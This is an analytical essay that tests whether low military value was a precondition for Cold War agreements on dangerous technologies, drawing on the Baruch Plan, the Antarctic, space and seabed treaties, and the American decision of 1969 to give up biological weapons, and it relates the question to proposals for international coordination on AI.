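# Low military value as a condition for Cold War agreements on dangerous technologies

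## The question and the Cold War agreements behind it

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, from the late 1940s to 1991. The two sides built arsenals large enough to destroy each other. They also signed more than a dozen agreements that restricted where a state could put certain weapons or how many it could have, and in a few cases banned it from having them at all. Scholars still disagree about why the two sides managed this for some weapons and not for others.

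One common answer, the low-value argument, is that rival blocs could agree to limit a dangerous technology only where both thought it marginal to their military power, as with biological weapons. On this view, they either failed to agree on technologies central to that power or agreed on terms that changed it little.

There are competing explanations. Perhaps the two sides limited the weapons that endangered them both, regardless of their military value. Perhaps they limited the weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Or perhaps scientists and officials changed governments' minds about a weapon's military value, in which case its low value was partly a result of their persuasion. A single treaty can fit two or three of these explanations.

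### Why the AI debate has taken it up

Few people in government or industry think advanced AI has only marginal value. If low military value is a precondition for agreement, rivals will not meaningfully limit AI, and there is little point in trying. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, come close to this conclusion. They expect independent, cutting-edge AI to be essential to any great power, for economic as well as military reasons, and put the likelihood that a treaty would limit such work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

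Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Given AI's "incredible economic and military value" and the lack of any real means of enforcement, he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop developing it. He made an exception for AI that helps people build biological weapons, and pointed to the existing treaties against such weapons as a precedent. His reasons go beyond low military value. The lack of enforcement concerns the difficulty of checking on a rival, and his hope for agreement on biological weapons rests on shared danger, since he thinks even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. He also mentioned danger in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, where he said that two evenly matched rivals would rationally keep developing so valuable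 a technology "absent very strong evidence of danger".

By September 2026, Amodei was proposing that democratic and authoritarian governments try to coordinate on AI. This is the third step of a plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for coordination as far as possible, with attention to how it would be verified. The essay mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American-Soviet negotiations on long-range nuclear missiles. Lorenzo Falcucci picked up that reference in a reader's letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, and suggested that talks on AI start, as SALT did, from a vulnerability that both sides recognise.

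Biological weapons in January and nuclear missiles in September are very different precedents. If Cold War agreements on dangerous technologies were possible only when the technology had low military value, the biological weapons precedent has little bearing on AI as a whole, and we would expect the nuclear missile agreement either to have limited little or not to have happened.

Specialists are divided too. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), argues the opposite. It holds that competing superpowers accepted arms reductions for pragmatic reasons, and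 that similar reasoning could remove some of the unsafe elements of the AI race.

### The two blocs and what they negotiated

The United States and its partners founded NATO, the military core of the Western bloc, in 1949, and the Soviet Union gathered its European allies in the Warsaw Pact in 1955. Agreement between the blocs mostly meant agreement between Washington and Moscow. The nuclear limits were largely bilateral, as a Quincy Institute brief points out, while China and the other nuclear powers usually stayed out and kept smaller forces. There were also treaties with many members, several of them led by the two superpowers.

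Nuclear weapons dominate the record of Cold War agreements. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), it is only a slight exaggeration to call the Cold War a conflict about nuclear weapons. Testing the low-value argument therefore largely means asking which nuclear limits restricted something of significant military value.

These are the main agreements and failures. Treaties are dated by their signature, and the rest by the proposal or talks.

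| Date | Agreement or negotiation | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | US plan for international control of atomic energy | Dangerous nuclear activities, under one world agency | No agreement |
| 1955 | Open Skies proposal | Flights over each other's territory | No agreement |
| 1958–63 | Comprehensive test ban talks | All nuclear tests | No agreement |
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | Treaty |
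| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests anywhere but underground | Treaty |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Treaty |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Treaty |
| 1971 | Seabed Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor | Treaty |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Biological and toxin weapons | Treaty |
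| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | Numbers of long-range missile launchers | Agreement |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | Treaty |
| 1973–89 | Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks | Troops in central Europe | No agreement |
| 1977 | Environmental Modification Convention | Altering weather or terrain as a weapon | Treaty |
| 1978–79 | Anti-satellite talks | Weapons against satellites | No agreement |
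| 1979 | SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | Treaty that never entered into force |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Treaty |
| 1990 | Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy arms | Treaty |
| 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | Long-range nuclear warheads and launchers | Treaty |

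The superpowers sometimes showed restraint without a formal agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts from antiquity onwards, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) give the examples of anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which neither side pursued as fully as it might have. They also call arms control the exception. States mostly compete in weapons with no limits at all, so a fair list of failures would be very long, and much of it would be cases where states never opened talks.

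### Arms control, monitoring and mutual vulnerability

Arms control is any agreement, formal or tacit, by which rivals limit the development, number, placement or use of weapons. It includes non-proliferation treaties, which keep a technology from spreading; bans, which forbid a weapon outright; arms-limitation treaties, which permit a weapon up to a certain number; and rules that restrict only what armies do with a weapon in war. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* uses a broader definition that includes any cooperative constraint on "security-related capabilities or behavior" among states whose interests partly conflict.

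Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, the American strategists whose 1961 book set out the classic Cold War theory of arms control, gave it three aims: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to make preparing for it cheaper. Arms control does not imply disarmament, since a treaty can serve the first aim and leave both arsenals nearly full. People who measure success by the number of weapons destroyed will therefore count more failures than Schelling and Halperin would have.

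Monitoring is gathering information on what the other side does. Verification is using that information to judge whether the other side is complying. For example, photographing a missile field by satellite is monitoring, and concluding from the photograph that the field holds no more missiles than the treaty allows is verification. Two governments can draw different conclusions from the same photograph. SALT I, SALT II and the ABM Treaty all relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other sensors that it can use without entering the other side's territory.

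In the first nuclear decade, Gallagher writes, Washington wanted proof that inspections would work before it accepted any limit on military capabilities. Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues proposed a lower standard, under which verification is "adequate" if it can deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent harm to national security. Small-scale cheating that goes unnoticed is tolerable under this standard. Inspectors on the ground can see more, but they may also see things that would help their own side in a war against the inspected country. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem, rather than military value, is the main obstacle to agreement.

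Under mutual vulnerability, each side can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. This requires a secure second strike, meaning that enough of each side's forces would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, which a large arsenal alone does not guarantee. Schelling and Halperin argued that mutual vulnerability gave two ideologically opposed governments one overriding common interest, avoiding all-out nuclear war. On their theory, the superpowers had reason to bargain over their most important weapons, whereas on the low-value argument one would expect such bargaining to fail.

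### Four readings of "precondition"

People who call low military value a precondition for agreement may mean quite different things, and different evidence counts against each.

- Rivals sign treaties only on weapons they think marginal. One treaty on a central weapon, signed by both sides, is enough to refute this.
- Rivals may sign treaties on central weapons, but only shallow ones. A treaty cuts deep if its members end up acting very differently from how they would have acted without it. To refute this reading one needs a case where a government gave up central weapons that it would otherwise have kept, and the hard part is knowing what it would otherwise have done.
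- Rivals may even promise deep cuts in central weapons, but they will not keep the promise. The counterexample here is a treaty on central weapons that both sides observed for a long time.
- Low value makes agreement more likely, and that is all.

The first three readings are strict. They put the probability of an agreement on a central weapon (signed, deep or kept, as the case may be) at zero, so one clear case to the contrary is fatal. The fourth makes a comparison:

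P(agreement | marginal weapon) > P(agreement | central weapon)

The fourth reading claims only that attempts at agreement succeed more often for marginal weapons than for central ones, so even several agreements on central weapons would not be enough to refute it. Testing it requires counting failures as well as successes, including negotiations that never began. Scharre and Lamberth hold roughly the fourth reading. They find that most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective, and they call it "oversimplified" to infer that no ban on a militarily valuable weapon is feasible.

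None of the four readings implies that rivals will agree whenever a weapon is marginal, since a precondition is not a guarantee. A broken treaty on a useless weapon is therefore no evidence against the strict readings. The readings also need to be assessed separately, because the same treaty can count against one and support another. If Moscow signed the BWC while secretly prizing the weapons it banned, that treaty counts against the first reading and in favour of the third.

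Whether an agreement was kept is also a matter of degree. Few agreements have had no violations, as Scharre and Lamberth note, and some last only until technology or politics changes. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, thirty-two years after signing it, and it is not obvious whether the treaty should count as kept.

### Four senses of "value"

A weapon is marginal if a state could lose it with little effect on its war plans, and central if those plans rely on it. How a weapon is classified depends on what one measures.

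A hypothetical country, Northland, has a war plan that lists 100 targets. Its submarines can hit 98 of them, and its land-based missiles can hit 40, including the two that the submarines cannot reach. Northland's rival proposes that both countries scrap their land-based missiles.

The missiles are formidable in absolute terms, since they could destroy 40 targets on their own, but they are worth very little relative to substitutes, because without them Northland would lose only two targets from its plan. If they also stand in the open and take hours to fuel, the rival would be tempted to destroy them first in a crisis, and their net value may be negative once that danger to Northland is counted. Now suppose that Northland's admirals underrate their own submarines, and the government believes that these can reach only 60 targets, none of them among the missiles' 40. The government would then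 believe that scrapping the missiles would lose Northland 40 targets, which makes them central by the beliefs of the time. Trials ten years later show that the true figure was two. If Northland signs an agreement on the missiles before those trials, one historian could record it as an agreement on a marginal weapon and another as an agreement on a central one, even if they agree on all the facts.

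The most useful sense of military value for explaining what governments did is how much a government believed a weapon added to its power, given its other weapons and the risks of holding it. This combines the last three senses, each of which has a difficulty.

The difficulty with substitutes is that the value of a type of weapon differs from the value of one more weapon of that type. According to a comparison reprinted in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second strike, while that of AI does not obviously level off. If that is right, both superpowers could have accepted a cap on numbers while losing little strategic value, even though neither would have considered giving up nuclear weapons altogether.

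Counting danger to the holder against a weapon's value can make the whole argument a tautology. If that danger includes the threat from a rival's copies, any government that signs a treaty has by definition decided that the weapon was not worth having, and no treaty could be a counterexample. Judging the weapon's value with the rival's forces held fixed avoids this problem. Accidents, theft and the temptation to strike first still lower the value of a state's own weapon, but the threat from the rival's version becomes a reason to trade that weapon away. A weapon with no value left after subtracting the dangers of owning it hardly needs a treaty, since its owner would do well to scrap it alone. Arms control is most useful where each side would keep the weapon if the other did, and would give it up if the other did too.

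It is hard to establish afterwards what governments believed about a weapon's value, partly because a successful ban affects the evidence. A state that stops work on a weapon in 1970 will have nothing impressive to show in 1990, and the weapon may look marginal because the treaty worked. Scharre and Lamberth add that governments may refuse to give up a new technology precisely because they do not yet know what it is worth.

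## The case that states agree only where little is at stake

Colin Gray, in *House of Cards* (1992), argued that arms control had never worked because it could not work. Gray was a British-born strategist who advised the American government and co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a research institute in Virginia whose authors favour stronger American nuclear forces and missile defences. His argument supplies much of the reasoning behind the low-value argument, though the two are not quite the same.

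### Gray's paradox

Gray called the problem the arms control paradox. It goes roughly like this:

1. Governments arm because they have political quarrels that they might have to fight over. The weapons follow from the quarrel.
2. The worse the quarrel, the more useful a limit on weapons would be, because war is more likely.
3. The worse the quarrel, the more each government wants its weapons, and the less willing it is to accept a limit that matters.
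4. If the quarrel fades, both governments need fewer weapons and can easily agree on a limit, but by then war is unlikely anyway.

Gray concluded, echoing the columnist George Will, that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". His evidence was the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the American-Soviet talks on long-range nuclear weapons from 1969 onwards. He thought the success of negotiations in both periods merely reflected how well the governments were getting on.

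Gray had already questioned whether the superpowers' weapons programmes were linked closely enough for the two sides to bargain over them. In a 1982 essay, the first in the collection Gray (2026), *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, he wrote that the Soviet defence establishment worked to five-year plans and responded far more to the overall size of the American effort than to individual American weapons. If so, an American offer to drop a particular missile would gain little in return, since few Soviet programmes were responses to that missile.

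After Gray's death, his NIPP co-founder Payne (2020) returned to the paradox in a tribute also called *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*. Payne cites Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said that political relations drove the success of arms control "much more than the other way around". Brown's claim is weaker than Gray's because it leaves room for some influence in the other direction. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* gives that influence more weight, arguing that the pursuit of restraint can itself help create better relations.

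Even if politics is the only cause, the four steps show only that the need for agreement rises with hostility while the willingness to agree falls. Useful agreements could still be possible. Suppose we could score hostility from 0 to 10, that a limit is worth having whenever the score is above 4, and that governments will accept one whenever it is below 6. Rivals who score 5 would need an agreement and be able to get one. Gray's argument holds only if these two ranges do not overlap, and only the historical record can settle whether they do.

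The paradox is hard to test against the historical record, because people judge hostility partly by whether governments are signing treaties. If they treat SALT I as the proof that relations had thawed by 1972, it cannot count as evidence against the paradox, and it is hard to see what evidence could.

### From hostile states to valuable weapons

The paradox concerns how hostile two states are, so on its own it predicts the same result for every weapon they might discuss in a given year. The low-value argument also needs a premise about the weapon itself, which NIPP's recent publications come close to supplying.

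Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, takes his title from Gray's subtitle and applies the paradox to the present. He argues that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control with Britain or France. It might want it with Russia and China, but in his view they are arming to overturn the international order that Washington hopes to preserve, so they will not accept limits that matter. Michaela Dodge repeated the "impossible or unimportant" formula at a NIPP symposium in September 2025, which the institute published as *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026). She said that real reconciliation leads naturally to lower military requirements, and cited the many agreements of the 1990s as evidence.

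The premise about weapons is clearest in the study that followed, *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. Dodge (2026) argues there that hostile countries will not consent to meaningful limits on capabilities that are "useful for advancing their priority interests". This is very nearly the low-value argument. For a given level of hostility, agreement depends on whether the weapon serves something the government badly wants. A hostile government can still sign away weapons that serve no such purpose, so the argument is consistent with treaties from the worst years of the Cold War.

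NIPP also argues that treaties have damaged American security, which is hard to reconcile with calling them unimportant. Trachtenberg's main example is the ABM Treaty. He says it kept the United States from building nationwide missile defences, while the Soviet Union went on to its greatest build-up of missiles designed to destroy American forces. If he is right about the harm, Washington gave up something valuable in a treaty with a hostile rival. NIPP could reply that hostile states never accept *mutual* limits that matter, and that democracies sometimes sign one-sided ones by mistake. That may be true, but the argument would then be about American misjudgement, and NIPP would be conceding that governments do sometimes bargain away valuable weapons.

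Another fallback argument is that hostile governments sign agreements and then cheat. Susan Koch, a former National Security Council official, described four cases of non-compliance to the NIPP symposium: Germany after the First World War, Iraq, North Korea, and a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that breached the ABM Treaty. Only the Soviet case ended well, when Moscow admitted the breach and dismantled enough of the radar to put it out of action. However, cases chosen because they were violations can't show how often states comply, and Moscow did at least give something up at Krasnoyarsk.

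### What makes a weapon easy to ban

Legal scholars have reached a similar view of military value by looking through the history of weapons law for what the successes had in common. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six criteria. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, considers only bans and names eight. The table is based on Scharre and Lamberth's summary of both, and a dash means the author has no separate criterion of that kind.

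| Feature | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | States resist regulating effective weapons | States resist banning weapons of proven use |
| Substitutes | – | Harder to ban if nothing else does the job |
| Novelty | Mixed record | – |
| Deployment | Harder once armies rely on the weapon | – |
| Injury | Harder if military medicine can treat the wounds | Easier if the weapon causes needless suffering |
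| Indiscriminate effects | – | Easier to ban |
| Disruption of the existing order | Powerful states try to regulate, and rarely succeed | – |
| Public feeling | Notoriety helps | Campaigns may help, but do not decide |
| Scope of the rule | – | Narrow, clear bans do better |
| Earlier rules | – | These help, unless the weapon has become more useful |
| Membership | – | Depends on how many states join, and which |

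Both authors treat effectiveness as arguably the most important feature. Crootof, writing about autonomous weapons, expects that states will not voluntarily give up weapons that are lawful and "uniquely effective". On this view, it matters whether other weapons can do the same job, not only how powerful a weapon is. In a Lawfare article, Crootof calls the ban on permanently blinding lasers by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. That ban still permits "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily, so armies kept a similar battlefield effect without the permanent injury.

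These lists are unweighted, so they don't show how much suffering or public anger would offset a given amount of military usefulness. They also draw heavily on rules about what armies may do in war, whereas two blocs bargaining over their peacetime arsenals face a somewhat different problem.

Scharre and Lamberth reorganise the criteria under two headings, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want a limit, which depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", meaning that it is inhumane, indiscriminate, or disruptive to the political or social order. Feasibility is whether states could make a limit work, which depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armies can comply, whether each side can tell if the other is complying, and how many states have to join. Arms control is most likely to succeed when both are high.

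They call military value the most important factor in desirability, because states want security above all. This is compatible with their warning against ruling out bans on valuable weapons, since the opposing factors together can still outweigh military value.

Scharre and Lamberth's comparison of nuclear and chemical weapons illustrates both claims. Nuclear weapons are more horrible, but they are also uniquely effective, and states have not abolished them. Poison gas is militarily useful too, since the threat of it alone forces soldiers to wear masks that make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. Most states have nevertheless refrained from using it, partly because of the suffering it causes and partly because they feared the enemy would reply in kind. Gas is a fair counterexample to the idea that states accept restraint only on useless weapons, but a limited one for the Cold War. Both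 superpowers kept large stocks of chemical weapons, so by not using them they gave up little that they could not quickly recover.

### Antarctica, space, the seabed and the weather

The low-value argument does best with four treaties that closed off places or methods in which neither superpower had invested much. (The BWC may be a fifth, depending on what one makes of Moscow's behaviour.)

Twelve states, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, about a year after Khrushchev's ultimatum over Berlin. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and all nuclear explosions on the continent, but there was little military activity there to stop. The US Navy had sent some 4,700 men south in 1946–47 on an expedition that also served as training for polar war, but its planners were thinking of war in the Arctic. Military rivalry in Antarctica was stronger among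 Britain, Argentina and Chile, whose territorial claims overlapped, and the treaty froze those claims without settling them. Governments could still use soldiers and military equipment for scientific work, and their navies kept their rights on the surrounding high seas.

The treaty also gave its main members the right to inspect one another's stations anywhere in Antarctica, at any time. The Soviet Union, which refused foreign inspectors at home, accepted them in a place where it had no military secrets. The clause can support either the low-value argument, that inspection was easy because nothing was at stake, or the view that secrecy is the real obstacle to agreement.

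The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned stationing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. It also banned military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies. The US Army had drawn up plans for a lunar outpost in 1959 but never received funding for it. In 1962, the United States announced that it had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to control and aim than a missile in a silo. The treaty did not restrict those missiles, although they travel through space on the way to their targets. Nor did it ban spy satellites, anti-satellite weapons or conventional weapons in orbit.

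One Soviet project came close to violating the treaty. In the mid-1960s Moscow began testing a missile that would carry a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had completed a full circuit, so that it could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. The Johnson administration decided in 1967 that this did not violate the treaty, because the weapon never completed an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear warhead. Moscow deployed it two years later. The ban therefore did not stop the one orbital system that either side was seriously building. This is good evidence for the low-value argument, because both governments interpreted the treaty in a way that allowed a weapon one of them wanted.

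The governments that negotiated the Seabed Treaty of 1971 kept the military systems they valued out of the ban. The Soviet draft of 1969 would have banned all military uses of the ocean floor. The United States refused because it relied on listening devices on the seabed to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and the structures for launching, storing or testing them, beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. Engineers had discussed putting missiles in capsules on the ocean floor, but neither side had a serious programme to deploy them, since submarines could move and were therefore better for launching missiles. The treaty did not restrict submarines, and it allowed a coastal state to put nuclear weapons on the seabed within its twelve-mile zone.

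The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 differs in that one superpower had used weather modification in war. Between 1967 and 1972 American aircraft flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Southeast Asia to try to prolong the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The results were doubtful. The United States renounced hostile climate modification in 1972, five years before signing the convention. Soviet scientists worked on suppressing hail to protect crops, but there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union had a comparable military programme.

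The convention bans the hostile use of environmental modification against another member if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators took these words to mean, roughly, several hundred square kilometres, a season, or serious harm to people or resources. States may still research and develop the techniques and use them for peaceful purposes. The ban also appears not to cover smaller hostile uses, such as causing a brief, local rainstorm.

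Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on taking weapons into new places such as the Moon and Antarctica succeeded only where the line was clear and deployment had low military value. That seems right, but they define success as restraining what states do, and it is hard to show that a ban restrained states from doing something none of them was about to do. Perhaps the treaties prevented programmes that would have started later. If so, they were more important than Gray's paradox implies, even though states gave up little by signing them.

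Timing may also explain why these treaties were easy. Scharre and Lamberth point out that an advance ban spares governments from giving up weapons their forces already depend on, and from fighting the officials who run them. In three of the four cases, almost nothing was in service. We cannot tell from these treaties alone how much it mattered that the weapons did not yet exist, and how much their low military value mattered.

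### The Baruch Plan

The 1946 attempt to control atomic weapons is the natural comparison, because everyone involved thought the stakes were enormous. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman to represent the United States, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment.

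The plan would come into force in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working. Until then, it would be the only country with the bomb.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Within three months of the convention entering into force, they would destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. Arrangements for international control would come later, and the veto would stay.

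On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, never put the plan into effect. Talks continued for about two more years, and the Soviet position shifted somewhat. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic international inspection of declared atomic facilities, and in 1948 it proposed that the ban and the controls start simultaneously. The United States and its partners thought the inspections too weak and continued to insist on international ownership or management. The Soviet Union carried out its first atomic test in August 1949.

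It is tempting to ask whether the value of the bomb or distrust over sequence and inspection sank the plan, but the two are not independent. Suppose a government gains B if both sides keep an agreement, loses V if it complies and its rival cheats, and gets nothing either way without an agreement. If it puts the chance of cheating at p, it should sign when:

(1 − p) × B > p × V, which is the same as p < B / (B + V)

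Suppose B is 1. For a ban on seabed missiles, V might be 0.1, since a rival who cheated would gain almost nothing. The government can then sign even if it thinks cheating is 90% likely. For the atomic bomb in 1946, V might be 9, and the government should refuse unless it thinks the chance of cheating is below 10%. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why an agreement needs more trust or inspection when the weapon is more valuable. Governments that distrusted each other just as much could therefore agree about the seabed but not about the bomb.

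The formula also shows where the low-value argument can go wrong. The chance of cheating that a government can tolerate depends on V relative to B. If the weapon is also so dangerous that a mutual limit would be worth 9, the government can tolerate a chance of up to 50%.

A better sequence and better inspections would probably not have won Soviet agreement to the plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not slow that work during the talks, even as he made concessions on inspection and timing. He also had a reason to refuse that inspections could not address: even if everyone complied perfectly, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not yet have built one. On the American side, Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was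 sure that others could not arm.

Still, secrecy was an obstacle in its own right. The American Baruch Plan would have put foreign managers and inspectors inside Soviet mines, laboratories and factories, and Moscow had reasons to keep them out whatever it thought about the bomb. In 1955 it also rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have limited no weapons and required only access. The Baruch Plan would have required Stalin both to give up the bomb and to open his country, and he would likely have refused either demand alone.

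## Why Washington and London gave up biological weapons

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other living agents to cause disease. They are the best case for the low-value argument, and an unusually well documented one. In 1969 American officials assessed the weapons' military value in secret papers, and most of them wanted to give the weapons up. In 1972 Washington, London and Moscow signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but included no inspections.

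### Britain separates germs from gas

Diplomats had long treated biological and chemical weapons as one subject. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but allowed states to keep making and storing them, and many governments joined only on condition that they could retaliate in kind. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons at the disarmament conference in Geneva in the summer of 1968 and gave its reasons in a working paper that August.

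The British conceded that verification, as negotiators normally understood it, was not possible for either chemical or biological weapons. The microbes an army might want also had medical and veterinary uses, and a state could produce them without special facilities. Britain still wanted a biological ban, because it thought the only alternative to unverifiable obligations was no new obligations at all. It expected governments to keep their chemical weapons until adequate checks existed, but biological weapons had no established place in warfare and people found them even more abhorrent.

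Without inspections, governments could do little to prevent cheating. As the Baruch Plan formula showed, a government can accept that risk if a rival's cheating would do it little harm. The British thought bans on chemical and biological weapons were both impossible to verify, and expected agreement only on biological weapons, which governments valued less. Their proposal is good evidence for the low-value argument and against the view that monitoring determines whether governments reach agreement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because abhorrence of a weapon could also make a ban attractive, whatever the weapon's military value.

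Britain had little to lose from a ban on biological weapons. By the late 1950s it had nuclear weapons, was cutting its defence budget, and had ended its offensive biological programme, keeping only defensive research. However, it had given up its offensive chemical weapons in the same period, so its own arsenal does not explain why it singled out biological weapons for a ban. It seems to have chosen them because it thought other governments would agree.

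Britain presented a draft treaty on 10 July 1969 that would have banned offensive research and the production, possession and use of biological weapons. It provided for no on-site verification, but the United Nations could investigate complaints. Many delegations, including the Soviet Union's, objected to handling biological weapons separately from chemical ones. In September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced a rival draft that covered both and left each state to enforce its own compliance.

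### The American review of 1969

On 30 April, Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, had asked for a review of American policy. He was worried about how the chemical and biological programmes were organised, national policy on them, and how they looked to the public. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, shared his concern. In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) directed an interagency committee to study the question and report by 5 September.

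The committee was the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, chaired by Ronald Spiers of the State Department. According to the summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the Defense Department was late with its contribution, and the group did not report until 15 October. On 30 October Kissinger chaired a meeting on the report in the White House Situation Room with officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the White House science office. Nixon's National Security Council took up the subject on 18 November.

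*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, found that the United States had run a biological programme since the Second World War without ever fully developing a policy for it. The group insisted on separating biological from chemical weapons, and the figures it collected show how different the two programmes were. The table adds a statement from the October meeting about American biological stocks, and Nixon's decision in November.

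| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | After an incubation period | Rapid |
| Yearly American spending | About $35 million | About $172 million (proposed for 1970) |
| American stocks | No militarily significant quantity of lethal agents | About 30,000 tons |
| Intelligence on Soviet stocks | Nothing useful | Majority estimate of 175,000–275,000 tons |
| Decision in November 1969 | Give up, except for defensive research | Keep for deterrence and retaliation |

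The main military objection to biological weapons was delay. If Moscow had secretly started an epidemic in the United States, American doctors would first have had to notice the outbreak and realise that it was not natural. Washington would then have had to identify the attacker, strike back with a disease of its own, and wait for people to fall ill. By then the reply would probably have achieved nothing on the battlefield, and the threat of it would have done little to deter the attack. Kissinger's briefing for the October meeting, *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (Office of the Historian), called the idea of biological deterrence and retaliation "doubtful at best".

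A second objection was that nobody could be confident of the results. Wind, temperature and terrain affected the weapons, people's reactions to infection varied, and some diseases might spread beyond the target. But the group raised the same concern about weather and terrain for chemical weapons, which the United States kept, so that concern alone cannot explain the decision to give up biological weapons.

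Nuclear weapons also reduced the value of biological ones. In an all-out exchange with the Soviet Union, biological weapons would kill people whom nuclear weapons would probably kill anyway. In a summary, National Security Council staff combined this point with the arguments about delay and reliability, and concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". This is a very clear statement that the weapons were marginal, in the sense that they had little value relative to substitutes.

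Some officials argued that nuclear weapons could replace chemical ones too. This argument was weaker because chemical weapons act fast enough to matter in a battle, and a reply in kind would force the attacker's soldiers to wear masks and protective clothing, as the defenders had to. In theory, the United States could use chemical weapons to answer a Soviet chemical attack in Europe without resorting to nuclear weapons, though Kissinger called it "inconceivable" that Washington would rely on them if the Soviets attacked Western Europe. A biological reply would have come too late to be an alternative to a nuclear one.

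### The Joint Chiefs' objection

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a full biological capability, and as far as Kissinger could establish, no one else did. The State Department had not yet taken a formal position, but Spiers said it would oppose them. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record the arguments of the Chiefs' representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy.

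Vannoy said the weapons would be "highly effective on a civilian population". He also wanted to keep the non-lethal weapons, which make people ill for some days, for use before an assault on an island. Vincent McRae of the science office replied that there was little data on how well this would work even on an island. The committee had noted that an enemy might not distinguish a disease meant to disable from one meant to kill.

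Vannoy argued that if the superpowers agreed on strict nuclear limits, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it. His point was that biological weapons had little military value only because nuclear weapons were plentiful. If he was right, a weapon's value depends partly on which treaties already exist, and giving up one weapon can make the next harder to give up. The nuclear limits of the 1970s left both sides with such large arsenals that the situation he described was unlikely to arise.

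Vannoy also told the meeting that the United States had "zero capability" to detect biological weapons production in another country without on-site inspection, and the CIA's representative agreed. Kissinger added that it would be even harder to tell whether a plant known to be making biological agents was doing so for offensive or defensive purposes. He asked whether Washington would mind on-site inspections at home, and Spiers said there would be complications.

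Despite this, the officials did not reject a treaty. William Cargo of the State Department observed that verification would matter less if the United States had already limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen agreed, and said that Washington could then argue for the treaty by pointing to what the United States would gain. They had in effect decided that the United States would lose almost nothing if a rival cheated, so a treaty that restrained only a few rivals would still be worthwhile.

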